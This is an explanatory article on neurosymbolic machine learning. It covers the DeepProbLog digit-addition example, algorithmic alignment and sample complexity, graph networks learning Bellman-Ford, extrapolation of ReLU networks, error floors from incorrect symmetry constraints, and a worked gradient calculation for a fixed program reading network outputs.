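# Neurosymbolic architectures: building known computations into neural networks

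## What it means to build a computation into a network

A neurosymbolic architecture is a machine-learning model in which people write part of the computation by hand and a neural network learns the rest from data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. The hand-written part stays fixed during training and can be a logic program, a plan for connecting smaller networks, a constraint solver or a symmetry known from physics. Designers build models this way so that they need fewer examples and give reliable answers on inputs unlike the training data. However, these models cannot compute some functions that an ordinary network could.

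Large language models also use hand-written computation. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers already extend what the leading models can do. Those tools are mostly separate from the model, whereas in a neurosymbolic architecture the designed computation is part of the model, and the network trains with it in place.

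### Adding two handwritten digits

The field's usual first example comes from *DeepProbLog* (2018), by Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, which introduced a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. Each training example is a pair of images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, labeled only with the sum of the two digits. For example, a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 have the label 8.

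An ordinary network for this task takes both images at once and chooses among the 19 possible sums, 0 to 18. From the sums alone, it has to learn both what the digits look like and how the hundred possible pairs of digits map onto those sums. The neurosymbolic model instead has a learned perception network that takes one image at a time and gives a probability to each of the ten digits. The digits are symbols, which are discrete variables with an intended meaning. A written rule, called the program, turns the digit probabilities into probabilities for each sum. Under this rule, the answer is Z if the first image shows X, the second shows Y, and Z is X plus Y. Because addition is built in, the model only has to learn to recognize digits.

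The model still has to learn the digits indirectly. The label 8 fits nine ordered pairs, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, so the model needs many overlapping examples to work out which shapes are which digits. The model with the written rule overtook the ordinary network within a few thousand training steps. With a small change to the program, a model trained only on single digits could also add three-digit numbers, a task to which the ordinary network did not generalize. Manhaeve and colleagues also tested a network that applies the same image-processing layers to each picture separately and then learns how to combine the results. This design builds in the knowledge that both pictures are the same sort of thing, but nothing about addition. It learned faster than the ordinary network and ended up more accurate, but did not catch up with the model with the rule.

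The perception network does not have to be trained on the task. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, kept the programs but replaced the trained recognizers with large pretrained models that they only prompted. The trained recognizer scored 11 percentage points higher on sums of five handwritten digits, while the pretrained models scored 39 points higher on a task about family relationships described in text. The pretrained models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the gap on most of the benchmarks narrowed as the models grew.

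### The terms

Curve fitting illustrates some of the field's basic terms. A model's hypothesis class is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its parameters. For the formula y = ax + b, the class is all straight lines. Expressivity is how large and varied that class is. Cubic curves are more expressive than lines, because every line is a cubic with two coefficients set to zero. If ten data points lie on a line, infinitely many wiggly curves also fit them, and whatever makes a learner return the line is its inductive bias.

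Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition. For a tolerated error ε and failure rate δ, the sample complexity of a true function g under a given learning method is the smallest number of examples from which the method produces a function f with P(‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε) ≥ 1 − δ on fresh inputs x. With exact data and no tolerance for error, learning a line takes two points and learning a cubic takes four.

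A hard constraint holds for every output, whatever the parameters. For example, most classifiers end with the softmax function, which turns scores s₁, s₂, … into e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ), so the outputs are always positive and add up to 1. Penalizing totals other than 1 during training would be a soft constraint, which would make such totals rarer but not rule them out. Marra and colleagues describe the difference as one between "encouraging compliance and enforcing it", since training can trade a penalty off against other goals.

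A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if f(gx) = g f(x). For example, shifting a photograph two pixels to the left also shifts a map of its edges two pixels to the left. The function is invariant if f(gx) = f(x). For example, swapping the two digit images leaves their sum unchanged. Deep Sets, an architecture for unordered collections, has invariance to order as a hard constraint. It runs the same small network on every item, adds up the results and passes the total to another network. The total is the same in any order, so no parameter setting can make the output depend on order.

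### Removing functions and easing their learning

Built-in structure can remove functions from the hypothesis class, or it can leave the class unchanged and make some of its functions easier to reach by training. Discussions of it often don't distinguish these two effects.

Building addition into the digit adder limits the functions it can learn. For example, it can't learn to output products instead of sums. Since 0 × 0 = 0 and 0 × 1 = 0, the perception network would have to read both a 0 and a 1 as zero, but then the adder would output 0 for 1 × 1 instead of 1. No amount of data would fix this. An ordinary network with enough outputs could easily learn the products.

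An architecture can also affect what a network learns without limiting what it can represent. The cleanest evidence is a comparison by Xu and colleagues between Deep Sets and graph neural networks, which process pairs of objects and repeatedly update each object from the others. Both architectures can approximate any continuous function that ignores the order of its inputs, so choosing one over the other doesn't rule out any of these functions. Xu and colleagues trained both until they fitted the training data perfectly, then tested them on new scenes by asking about the colours of the two objects furthest apart. Only the graph networks generalized. A plain fully connected network, which can represent everything a graph network can and more, failed even on a simpler task that both of the others solved.

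Their explanation is algorithmic alignment, a match between a network's parts and the steps of an algorithm that solves the task. For example, the Bellman-Ford algorithm finds shortest paths by repeatedly setting each node's distance to the minimum, over its neighbours, of the neighbour's distance plus the length of the connecting edge. A graph network's architecture already includes the repetition and the loop over neighbours, so its learned parts only have to learn the update. A plain network has to learn the whole loop, which by their analysis takes many more examples.

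Training may not find the right function even when a network can represent it. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) wrote Bellman-Ford directly into the weights of a graph network, which then computed the algorithm exactly without training. Trained graph networks averaged about 87% on the same problem when the test graphs were larger than the training graphs. On depth-first search, which follows one branch of a graph at a time, trained networks scored about 12% on larger graphs and roughly 99% on graph sizes they had seen. The Bellman-Ford comparison is slightly uneven, because Saldyt and Kambhampati had to add two small components to the network to write the algorithm into its weights. There is other evidence that gradient descent can settle in a poor solution even when a good one exists, and *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) reports that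 two target functions of the same size can differ in how often this happens.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks it is never worth removing functions from the set a model can represent. He fits data with a high-order polynomial Σⱼ wⱼxʲ and adds a penalty Σⱼ γʲwⱼ² with γ > 1, so that higher powers are penalized more heavily. The model then uses simple terms where they suffice and complicated ones where the data require them. In his tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial at every training set size. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) draws the same contrast between hard biases, which shrink the space of solutions, and soft ones, which guide the search within it. Wilson's case is strong where the aim is accurate prediction, but it does not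 help a designer who needs an output never to break a rule, because even a strong soft bias leaves rule-breaking solutions possible.

### Why a discrete rule gets in the way of training

Networks learn by gradient descent on a loss function, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each parameter would raise the loss, and training takes a small step in the opposite direction: new parameters = old parameters − λ × gradient, where λ sets the step size. Backpropagation computes the gradient for a parameter early in the network by multiplying the sensitivities of every later step, working back from the loss. If any of those sensitivities is zero, the product is zero. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) therefore note in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* that every component of the network has to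 be differentiable.

Suppose the perception network gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.60, and the program takes the most likely digit. If a small change to a parameter raises the probability to 0.61, the program still receives a 3, the sum is still 8 and the loss is unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At the point where another digit becomes the most likely, the sum jumps and the gradient is undefined.

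DeepProbLog avoids the problem by passing probabilities through the rule instead of single digits. *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2026) instead computes the answer with exact true-or-false logic, then sends the gradient back through a smooth approximation of that logic. Other methods train a smooth version throughout and round it off at the end, which can make the result much worse. In *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026), where networks search for a formula that fits some data, 77% of 5,376 runs fitted well in smooth form, but only 32% still did after conversion into an actual formula.

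The rule itself, however, need not be smooth. Marra and colleagues list the belief that it must be smooth as one of the field's misconceptions. Training needs a signal for the network's parameters, but this signal can be obtained without differentiating the program. One way is to have a logic engine work out which symbols would agree with the known answer, then train the network on those symbols as if they were labels.

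### Where the designed part can sit

The digit adder sits after the network and reads its outputs. Designed computation can also be in the wiring, where the designer decides which learned modules exist and which feeds which, as with the graph network's loop over neighbours. It can be a layer, such as a solver that takes learned scores and returns the best assignment that obeys a set of rules. It can also be a symmetry that every layer respects. Convolutional networks, the classic image models, apply the same weights at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output of every layer. In practice this symmetry is only approximate. Wilson notes that sampling artefacts break it, and that some image models without the constraint are closer to shift-equivariant after training than convolutional networks are.

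The idea began with putting knowledge in a network's starting weights. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990), in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, and then more fully Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, compiled if-then rules from the biological literature into a network called KBANN. The rule "A if B and C and D and not E" becomes a unit with a weight of ω from each of B, C and D, a weight of −ω from E, and a threshold of (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions without a "not". Here P is 3, so with their usual ω = 4 the threshold is 10. When all the conditions hold, the input is 12 and the unit's output is about 0.88; when any one fails, the input is at most 8 and the output is 0.12 or less. KBANN then adds links of near-zero weight that the rules do not mention, to give the network room to move away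 from the rules, and ordinary training adjusts everything.

On 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters (stretches that precede genes), the rules alone recognized no promoters. With few training examples, KBANN's error was about 20 percentage points lower than a standard network's, and with the largest training set it was still about 4 points lower. On a bigger problem, finding the boundaries at which cells cut out surplus DNA, KBANN had a similar advantage with few examples, but with the most data its error was 2 points higher. Towell and Shavlik suggested that the rules for this problem were too sparse, or that they held the network close to the solution they described. A network with KBANN's wiring and random starting weights did no better than a standard one, so the wiring alone did not explain the gain.

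### Prior knowledge against data

In their report on a workshop that the French research agency CNRS held in October 2026, Marra and colleagues call the balance between prior knowledge and data a recurring tension in the field. Rules can supply structure and enforce safety, but incorrect or overly restrictive rules can lower performance or make solutions less like the data. They list as open questions what knowledge to encode, how strongly to enforce it and under which assumptions.

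Towell and Shavlik had already measured part of this by deliberately damaging their promoter rules. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm, and KBANN still beat a standard network with one added for every two real ones. Removing rules hurt sooner, and KBANN kept its advantage only while no more than about 10% were missing. Reversing conditions, so that a rule required the opposite of the truth, did the most damage, and at 30% KBANN was worse than a network with no rules. All of these networks could at least partly correct a bad rule through training, whereas a program fixed behind a perception network doesn't change with more data.

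## What correct structure saves and what wrong structure costs

A trained model can go wrong in two ways. Its hypothesis class may contain no function close to the truth, or it may contain one that training on limited data fails to find. Write f* for the best function in the class and f̂ for the function that training returns. Then

error(f̂) = error(f*) + [error(f̂) − error(f*)].

The first term is the approximation error, which more data cannot reduce. The term in brackets is the estimation error, which usually shrinks as the data grow. Suppose the truth is y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight line is flat, at y = 1/3, and its mean squared error is 4/45, or about 0.09, however much data there is. A cubic can reproduce x² exactly, so its approximation error is zero. But it has four coefficients to estimate instead of two, so it may do worse than the line on a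 few noisy points.

Correct built-in structure lowers the estimation error without changing the approximation error. Wrong structure can also lower the estimation error, but it raises the approximation error. Both errors are defined for new inputs of the same kind as the training data. The survey *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) treats performance on a different kind of input, such as larger graphs, as a separate problem. A model can be nearly perfect within its training range and fail just outside it.

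### How much data a matching structure saves

Algorithmic alignment has an exact definition. Xu and colleagues take a true function g and a network made of n modules, each a small trainable network. Suppose there are functions f₁, …, fₙ such that the whole network computes g when each fᵢ takes the place of module i. The network then aligns with g at the value M if

n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ, ε, δ) ≤ M.

Here C(fᵢ, ε, δ) is the sample complexity of step fᵢ at error ε and failure rate δ. A small M means the task divides into steps that are all easy to learn. One hard step makes the alignment poor, because the formula multiplies the largest sample complexity by the number of modules. With three modules whose steps need 100, 100 and 5,000 examples, the smallest possible M is 15,000. Finding the best division of a task is difficult in general, but any division with a small M gives a useful bound.

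Xu and colleagues then prove that a network aligned with g at the value M can learn g from M examples, with an error and failure rate within a constant factor of ε and δ. The proof goes through the modules in order. Each module receives slightly wrong inputs from the module before it, both during training and afterwards. The proof assumes that a learned module magnifies an error in its input by at most a factor L₁, and that small shifts in the training inputs change the learned module by at most L₀ times the shift. Leaving aside the sums that networks take between modules, the error after module k then satisfies

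eₖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁) eₖ₋₁ + ε.

If L₀ + L₁ is 2, the errors after successive modules are at most ε, 3ε, 7ε, 15ε and 31ε. For a network of fixed depth, the bound is still a constant multiple of ε, so the theorem holds, but the constant can be large in a long chain of modules. Summing over many objects between modules makes it even larger.

The theorem's strongest assumption is that the modules learn one after another, each with correct labels for its own step. In practice, designers usually have labels only for the final answer and train all the modules together. Xu and colleagues test this case by experiment but leave the theory to future work. The assumption is more realistic when the algorithm is known, because running it produces the missing labels. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a field called neural algorithmic reasoning, in which researchers train networks on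 the intermediate states of algorithms for searching, sorting and finding paths.

A corollary puts a size on the saving for one simple task. There are ℓ objects, each a number Xᵢ, and the answer is the sum of (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)² over all pairs. For the wide two-layer networks in the analysis, a function of the form Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ·x)^pⱼ has a sample bound proportional to

(Σⱼ pⱼ |αⱼ| ‖βⱼ‖^pⱼ + log(1/δ)) / ε².

A graph network applies the same module to every pair of objects and adds up the results, so the module only has to learn (x − y)². That is one term with β = (1, −1) and p = 2, and it contributes 2 × (√2)² = 4 to the sum in the bound. A plain network receives all the objects at once and has to learn the whole expression, which has a separate term for each pair. Each term contributes 4, so the sum is about 4ℓ² for ℓ objects, or 2,500 for 25 objects. Adding up many slightly wrong results also increases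 the error, but equally for both networks, so the plain network's bound is larger by a factor of order ℓ².

Both figures are upper bounds on the data needed. The plain network's larger upper bound does not prove that it needs more examples, so evidence for the saving must also come from experiments.

### Shortest paths, step by step

Take four towns, S, A, B and C, with roads S–A of length 1, A–B of length 2, S–B of length 5 and B–C of length 1. To find every town's distance from S, Bellman-Ford starts with 0 for S and infinity for the rest, and then repeats its update for every town u:

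distance(u) ← the minimum, over u itself and its neighbours v, of distance(v) + length(v, u),

where a town's distance to itself is 0.

| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In round 1, B's distance is 5, using only the direct road. In round 2, the route through A shortens it to 1 + 2 = 3. C's distance in round 2 is 6 because it is still computed from B's old value, and round 3 corrects it to 4.

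A graph network already has the rounds and the loop over neighbours built in, so its modules only have to learn the update. If the network combines the results at each town by taking their minimum, the modules just have to learn to add a distance to a road length. If it sums the results, as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the modules also have to imitate the minimum, for instance through the approximation min(x₁, x₂, …) ≈ −log Σ e^(−xᵢ). This is harder than adding but still fairly simple.

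A plain network needs 36 additions to do the same computation for four towns, one for each of the 12 ordered pairs of towns in each of the three rounds, plus the minimums. Each addition has its own weights, so training on the road from A to B doesn't adjust the weights for the road from B to C.

### Four tests of alignment

The furthest-pair comparison was one of four increasingly complex tests that Xu and colleagues ran on models that all fitted their training data perfectly.

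In the simplest task, each example had 25 treasures with a location, a colour and a value from 0 to 100, and the models had to subtract the lowest value from the highest. After 50,000 training examples, a plain network got 9% of test cases right. Answering 97 every time would score about the same, because the highest and lowest of 25 random values differ by exactly 97 in about 9% of cases. Deep Sets scored 96%. When Xu and colleagues sorted the treasures by value first, the plain network scored 100%. On a sorted list the answer is the last value minus the first, which a plain network learns easily. Sorting performed a step of the algorithm that the network's structure lacked, so a designer can put knowledge into the input as well as into the architecture.

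On the second task, finding the furthest pair of treasures, Deep Sets scored 21% and graph networks more than 90%. Xu and colleagues explain the failure with a short proof that a sum over single objects, which is what Deep Sets computes, cannot express a distance. Suppose g(x, y) is zero exactly when x = y and equals f(x) + f(y) for some f. Setting y = x gives 2f(x) = 0 for every x, so f and g are zero everywhere, which contradicts g being nonzero for different objects. Deep Sets can represent the right answer, because the network that follows the sum can do the comparisons. But that network has to learn the whole loop over pairs, and 60,000 examples were not enough.

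The shortest-path task was a game in which a trainer starts at level zero and has to defeat a given monster, but may beat others first to gain levels. Each fight costs the distance travelled times the difference in levels, and the model has to give the lowest total cost. The models had to learn this cost formula along with the search. The best routes went through three to seven other monsters. Only graph networks with at least four rounds generalized, with four rounds reaching 94% accuracy and seven reaching 95%. Bellman-Ford needs seven rounds for these games, but a variant that searches from both ends needs only four. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the four-round network's accuracy by 23%, but raised that of Deep Sets, which is badly aligned with the task, by only 0.2%.

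The last task was subset sum, which is to decide whether some subset of six whole numbers between −200 and 200 adds up to zero. Graph networks did poorly. Xu and colleagues built a network that searches exhaustively, running the same small network on every subset and taking the maximum of the results, and it scored 98%. A standard dynamic program can solve subset sum when the numbers are small. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute the graph networks' failure to dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes Bellman-Ford, being unable to solve problems this hard. But the standard program keeps a table of reachable totals, and a graph network with one node per number has nowhere to store it, so the failure still fits the idea of alignment. The exhaustive design reduces the data needed but not the computation, which grows with the number of subsets, from 64 for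 six numbers to more than a billion for thirty.

For all four tasks, the experimenters knew an algorithm that solved the problem. Xu and colleagues write that when no such algorithm is known, designers will need an automatic search over possible structures.

### Beyond the training range

The theorem covers test inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same lead author, examines what happens outside that distribution. It studies networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a function made of straight pieces. The paper proves that along any direction from the origin, the output of a wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line, with a deviation that shrinks like 1/t at distance t. In experiments with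 networks of many depths and widths, the output straightened almost immediately beyond the training data. A network trained on y = x² between −1 and 1 would continue roughly along its slope at the edge, so at x = 3 it would give about 5 instead of 9.

These networks therefore extrapolate a function only if it is close to linear along every ray from the origin. In the experiments they failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. They succeeded on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of absolute values, which is linear along each ray. Even for a linear function, the training inputs have to cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign, the error outside the training range rose sharply.

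For Bellman-Ford, how well a graph network extrapolates depends on its combining operation. If the network combines by minimum, the learned module only has to add a distance and an edge length, a linear function that it can extrapolate to lengths outside the training range. If the network combines by sum, the module has to compute the minimum itself, which is not linear, and it becomes inaccurate outside that range. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter form of alignment for extrapolation, in which the architecture contains every nonlinear step and the modules learn only linear ones. On graphs with unseen sizes, structures and edge weights, networks with a built-in minimum found shortest paths well and networks with sums did not. Within the training range, the built-in minimum mattered much less, because a module can approximate a minimum wherever it has examples.

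The nonlinear step can also go into the input. Predicting how bodies move under gravity involves dividing by the cube of the distance between them. Xu and colleagues computed that term for each pair in advance and gave it to the network as a feature. This added no new information, since the network already had the positions and masses, but it then extrapolated much better to unseen masses and distances.

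The proof for graph networks covers only one very simple task, finding the maximum degree (the largest number of connections of any node), and assumes infinitely wide networks and infinitely small training steps. The experiments go beyond this case, but they also show that extrapolation depends heavily on the training graphs. When every node in the training graphs had the same number of connections, the models extrapolated poorly on the maximum-degree task even with the right operation built in. The designer also has to know which nonlinear step the task needs, or search for it.

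### From a network that can to a network that does

Saldyt and Kambhampati found that a graph network that can run Bellman-Ford exactly may still not learn to do so. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for Bellman-Ford in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. They used a graph network that combines messages by taking their minimum, trained it on a small set of very simple graphs, most of them single chains of nodes, and penalized the number of nonzero weights. They prove that if the penalized loss comes within a small ε of its lowest possible value, the network's distances are correct to within a factor of 1 ± Mε on graphs of any size, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set.

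Running K rounds of Bellman-Ford on an L-layer network with m-layer modules takes mL + mK + K nonzero weights, or ten when K, L and m are all 2. Nerem and colleagues count weights to show that any network accurate on the training graphs needs at least that many. A network with exactly the minimum has no weights left for any other computation, and the training graphs then determine the values of its weights. A low enough loss on a few tiny graphs therefore guarantees that the network will work on huge ones, which ordinary test sets cannot do.

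Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of nonzero weights, so Nerem and colleagues penalized the weights' total size instead. After training on two rounds of Bellman-Ford, the penalized network had a test error of 0.006 on graphs of up to 200 nodes, compared with 0.288 for the same network without the penalty. They then ran each trained network three times in a row to compute six rounds on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, where the relative error was 0.004 with the penalty and 0.095 without it. These are two-layer networks learning a tiny piece of one algorithm, and the guarantee depends on a chosen set of training graphs as well as on the architecture.

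The choice of training data matters in the same way for transformers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine whether two nodes are connected in graphs of diameter up to 3^L, where the diameter is the longest of the shortest paths between nodes. If most training graphs are within that limit, the model learns the exact algorithm. If most are beyond it, the model learns a shortcut that guesses from how many connections each node has, because no setting of the weights can solve the oversized graphs and the shortcut still lowers the loss. Removing those graphs from the training data made standard transformers learn the exact algorithm too.

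Other recent work extends alignment to more algorithms and more ways of training. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) takes up a family of approximation algorithms, which Xu and colleagues had left for later. It proves that an eight-layer network with suitable weights can reproduce every intermediate quantity of one such algorithm, but not that training finds those weights. Le and Weber's *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) shows that a designer can transfer a learned graph skill from a large model to a small aligned graph network if simple versions of the algorithm can be read off the large model's internal activity by a linear formula. It also proves that the small model's structure matters. A graph network can easily compute whether a path of at most two steps connects two given nodes, but an ordinary decision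 tree for this task must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of nodes. The transfer method is efficient only for a fixed number of nodes, a constant number of rounds and a simple update rule, and its running time grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

Some designs keep numbers away from the learned parts because those parts have trouble with numbers outside the training range. One recent design, described in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026), gives each node a discrete state and updates those states separately from the arithmetic. Researchers are also beginning to identify the steps a trained model performs. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) traced small groups of neurons that carry out particular computations in graph networks trained on algorithms, and found that a network trained on several related tasks reuses parts of these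 groups. General theory is still limited, as *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) notes, and *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* describes the existing results as tied to particular architectures and kinds of algorithm.

### The floor under a wrong symmetry

Misaligned modules mostly increase the amount of training data a network needs. A wrong hard constraint reduces accuracy in a way that more data can't fix, and for symmetries the reduction can be calculated exactly. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the calculation for a classifier that is invariant to a set of transformations, such as rotations.

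Group the inputs into orbits, where an orbit is everything that the transformations can turn a given input into. An invariant model gives the same answer to every input in an orbit. Suppose the true labels within one orbit differ. Whatever single label the model chooses, it is wrong on all the inputs in the orbit that have another label. It does best by choosing the label that carries the most probability, and its error there is the probability of the rest. Adding up this leftover probability over all orbits gives a floor:

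error(h) ≥ Σ over orbits of min over labels y of P(input is in the orbit and its true label is not y).

The bound is tight because a model that can assign any label to each orbit can reach the floor by choosing each orbit's majority label. The bound holds for any number of training examples.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible inputs, x₀ to x₃, and a transformation that swaps x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. A model that is invariant to this transformation must give the same answer for both inputs in each pair. This causes no error on x₂ and x₃, which have the same label. But x₀ and x₁ have different labels and occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, so the model must get at least one of them wrong. Its best option is to give both x₁'s label, which makes it wrong on x₀ and limits its accuracy to 70%. A table with one entry per input would get all four right after one example of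 each.

The same argument applies to predicting a number, with an average in place of a majority. The best single answer for an orbit is the mean of its true values, and the lowest possible expected squared error is their variance. If two equally likely inputs in an orbit have true values of 1 and 3, an invariant model does best by answering 2 for both, with a squared error of 1.

A 6 turned through half a circle becomes a 9, so a model that is invariant to such turns must give every 6 and its matching 9 the same label and get at least one of them wrong. If each digit makes up a tenth of the data, the model's error rate is at least 10%. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network and a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror images on printed and handwritten digits. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent, along with the theoretical maximum for printed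 digits.

| Digit | Printed, ordinary | Printed, invariant | Printed, ceiling | Handwritten, ordinary | Handwritten, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.6 | 92.5 | 90 | 98.2 | 96.2 |
| 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 50 | 98.0 | 93.7 |
| 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 | 50 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 100 | 98.5 | 95.0 |

The invariant network exceeded its predicted accuracy limit on printed digits, probably because in some fonts a turned 9 is not quite a 6. The limit assumes a perfect match, and the network can use any difference between the two. Handwritten 6s and 9s differ more when turned, and accuracy on them fell less. The largest drop on handwriting was for the digit 2, because a flipped handwritten 2 can look like a 5, which a designer who considered only 6 and 9 would have missed.

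Wang and colleagues also trained a robot controller that mirrors its action whenever the scene is mirrored. This is correct for stacking two blocks but wrong for the other task, pushing a red block left and a yellow one right. If a fraction c of the jobs are stacking, the theory gives a maximum success rate of 0.5 + 0.5c, or 75% for an even mix. The trained controller's success rate followed this limit closely.

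Even when a symmetry rules out no correct answer on real inputs, it can make the answer harder to learn. Sometimes the transformation turns every real input into one that never occurs, so no two real inputs with different labels share an orbit, and the error floor is zero. In a second version of the sorting task, the left and right sides of the table had slightly different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene had its shades on the wrong sides and never occurred. The mirror-symmetric controller could in principle tell left from right by the shades, but it had to learn to, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time against 99.5% for an ordinary network. In other experiments a symmetry of this kind has helped, and nobody yet has a general rule for predicting which will happen.

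A wrong symmetry can also make a model's confidence less reliable. A well-calibrated classifier is right, for example, about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, extended the error floors to calibration and found in experiments that mismatched symmetry can increase calibration error. This matters to designers who plan to use low confidence to detect a model's mistakes.

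### When partly wrong structure is still the best choice

A structure that leaves an error floor above zero can still be worth using when examples are few. Suppose an ordinary network's estimation error is 1/√n with n examples. A network invariant to four transformations learns about as much from n examples as the ordinary network does from 4n, so suppose its estimation error is 1/√(4n), plus a floor of 0.01 because the symmetry is slightly wrong. The two networks have the same total error when 1/(2√n) = 0.01, or n = 2,500, and the invariant network is better only with fewer examples than that. These numbers are invented, but Towell and Shavlik's rules for DNA boundaries showed the same pattern.

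Petrache and Trivedi (2023) analyze this trade in general terms in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, starting with a bound on the saving. For data that vary in D dimensions, a standard bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks like n^(−1/D), where n is the number of training examples. A symmetry that removes one dimension improves this to n^(−1/(D−1)). With D = 4, the symmetry reduces the number of examples needed to bring this factor down to 0.1 from 10,000 to 1,000.

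They then let the model respect only a fraction λ of the possible transformations. If it respects them exactly and there are enough examples, the part of their error bound that depends on λ is

(Cλ^(1/d))² + C₁/√(nλ),

where d measures the dimension of the set of transformations, and C and C₁ are constants. The first term is the approximation error, which grows as the designer imposes more symmetry. It is larger for tasks whose true answer changes quickly as the input changes. The second is the cost of limited data, which falls with more symmetry. Their sum has a single lowest point, so there is a best amount of symmetry to impose, and it can be well short of all of it. The formula also gives the effect of more data. For d = 1 the best λ is proportional to n^(−1/5), as long as it is below 1, so a designer with 32 times as much data should impose half as much symmetry.

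Their analysis also covers models that respect a symmetry only approximately. If a transformation may change the model's loss by up to ε, the bound gains a term 2ε, but the approximation term falls to (Cλ^(1/d) − ε)² and reaches zero once ε is large enough. A small tolerance therefore helps when the symmetry is badly wrong, but only loosens the bound when the symmetry is right. It also gives up the guarantee that a hard constraint provides.

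The theorem is more useful for understanding the tradeoff than for choosing λ. It combines upper bounds on the two errors, and Petrache and Trivedi do not expect the resulting optimum to be sharp. The approximation term depends on how fast the true function can vary, not on its symmetries, so the formula's optimum can be less than full symmetry even for a perfectly symmetric task. The theorem also excludes some important cases, including reorderings of a set, the symmetry built into Deep Sets and graph networks. Calculating the error floors of Wang and colleagues requires knowing how the inputs are distributed and how their labels change under the transformation, which is most of what a designer without a correct symmetry lacks. In practice, designers often have to train both models and compare them at the amount of data available. Berman and colleagues list diminishing benefits on very large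 datasets among the known drawbacks of built-in symmetry, and the dispute over whether molecular models should have symmetry built in or learn it from data is partly about how large a dataset must be before the benefits diminish.

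## A fixed program that reads the network's outputs

The digit adder follows the most common neurosymbolic design, in which a perception network assigns probabilities to symbols and a fixed program reads them. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the symbol combinations that produce it, and training raises this sum for the correct answer.

Suppose the perception network reads image A as a 3 with probability 0.8 and as an 8 with probability 0.2, and reads image B as a 5 with probability 0.9 and as a 6 with probability 0.1. There are four possible combinations:

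| Image A | Image B | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

Multiplying the probabilities treats the two readings as independent, which is a choice of the modeller and not a requirement of the field.

The model's best guess is 8, but suppose the label is 13. Only 8 + 5 gives 13, so P(13) = p_A(8) × p_B(5) = 0.18. The derivative of this product is p_B(5), or 0.9, with respect to p_A(8), and p_A(8), or 0.2, with respect to p_B(5). The derivative with respect to p_A(3) is zero, because no digit added to 3 makes 13.

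The usual loss is −log P(13), which is 1.71 here. Training changes the probabilities by changing the scores that the network feeds into its softmax function. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is p − q, where p is the current probability of that reading and q is its probability once the label is known. Given the label 13, image A must be an 8 and image B must be a 5, so q is 1 for those readings and 0 for the others.

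| Reading | p | Derivative of P(13) | q | Derivative of the loss for the score, p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| A is 8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.8 |
| B is 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| B is 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |

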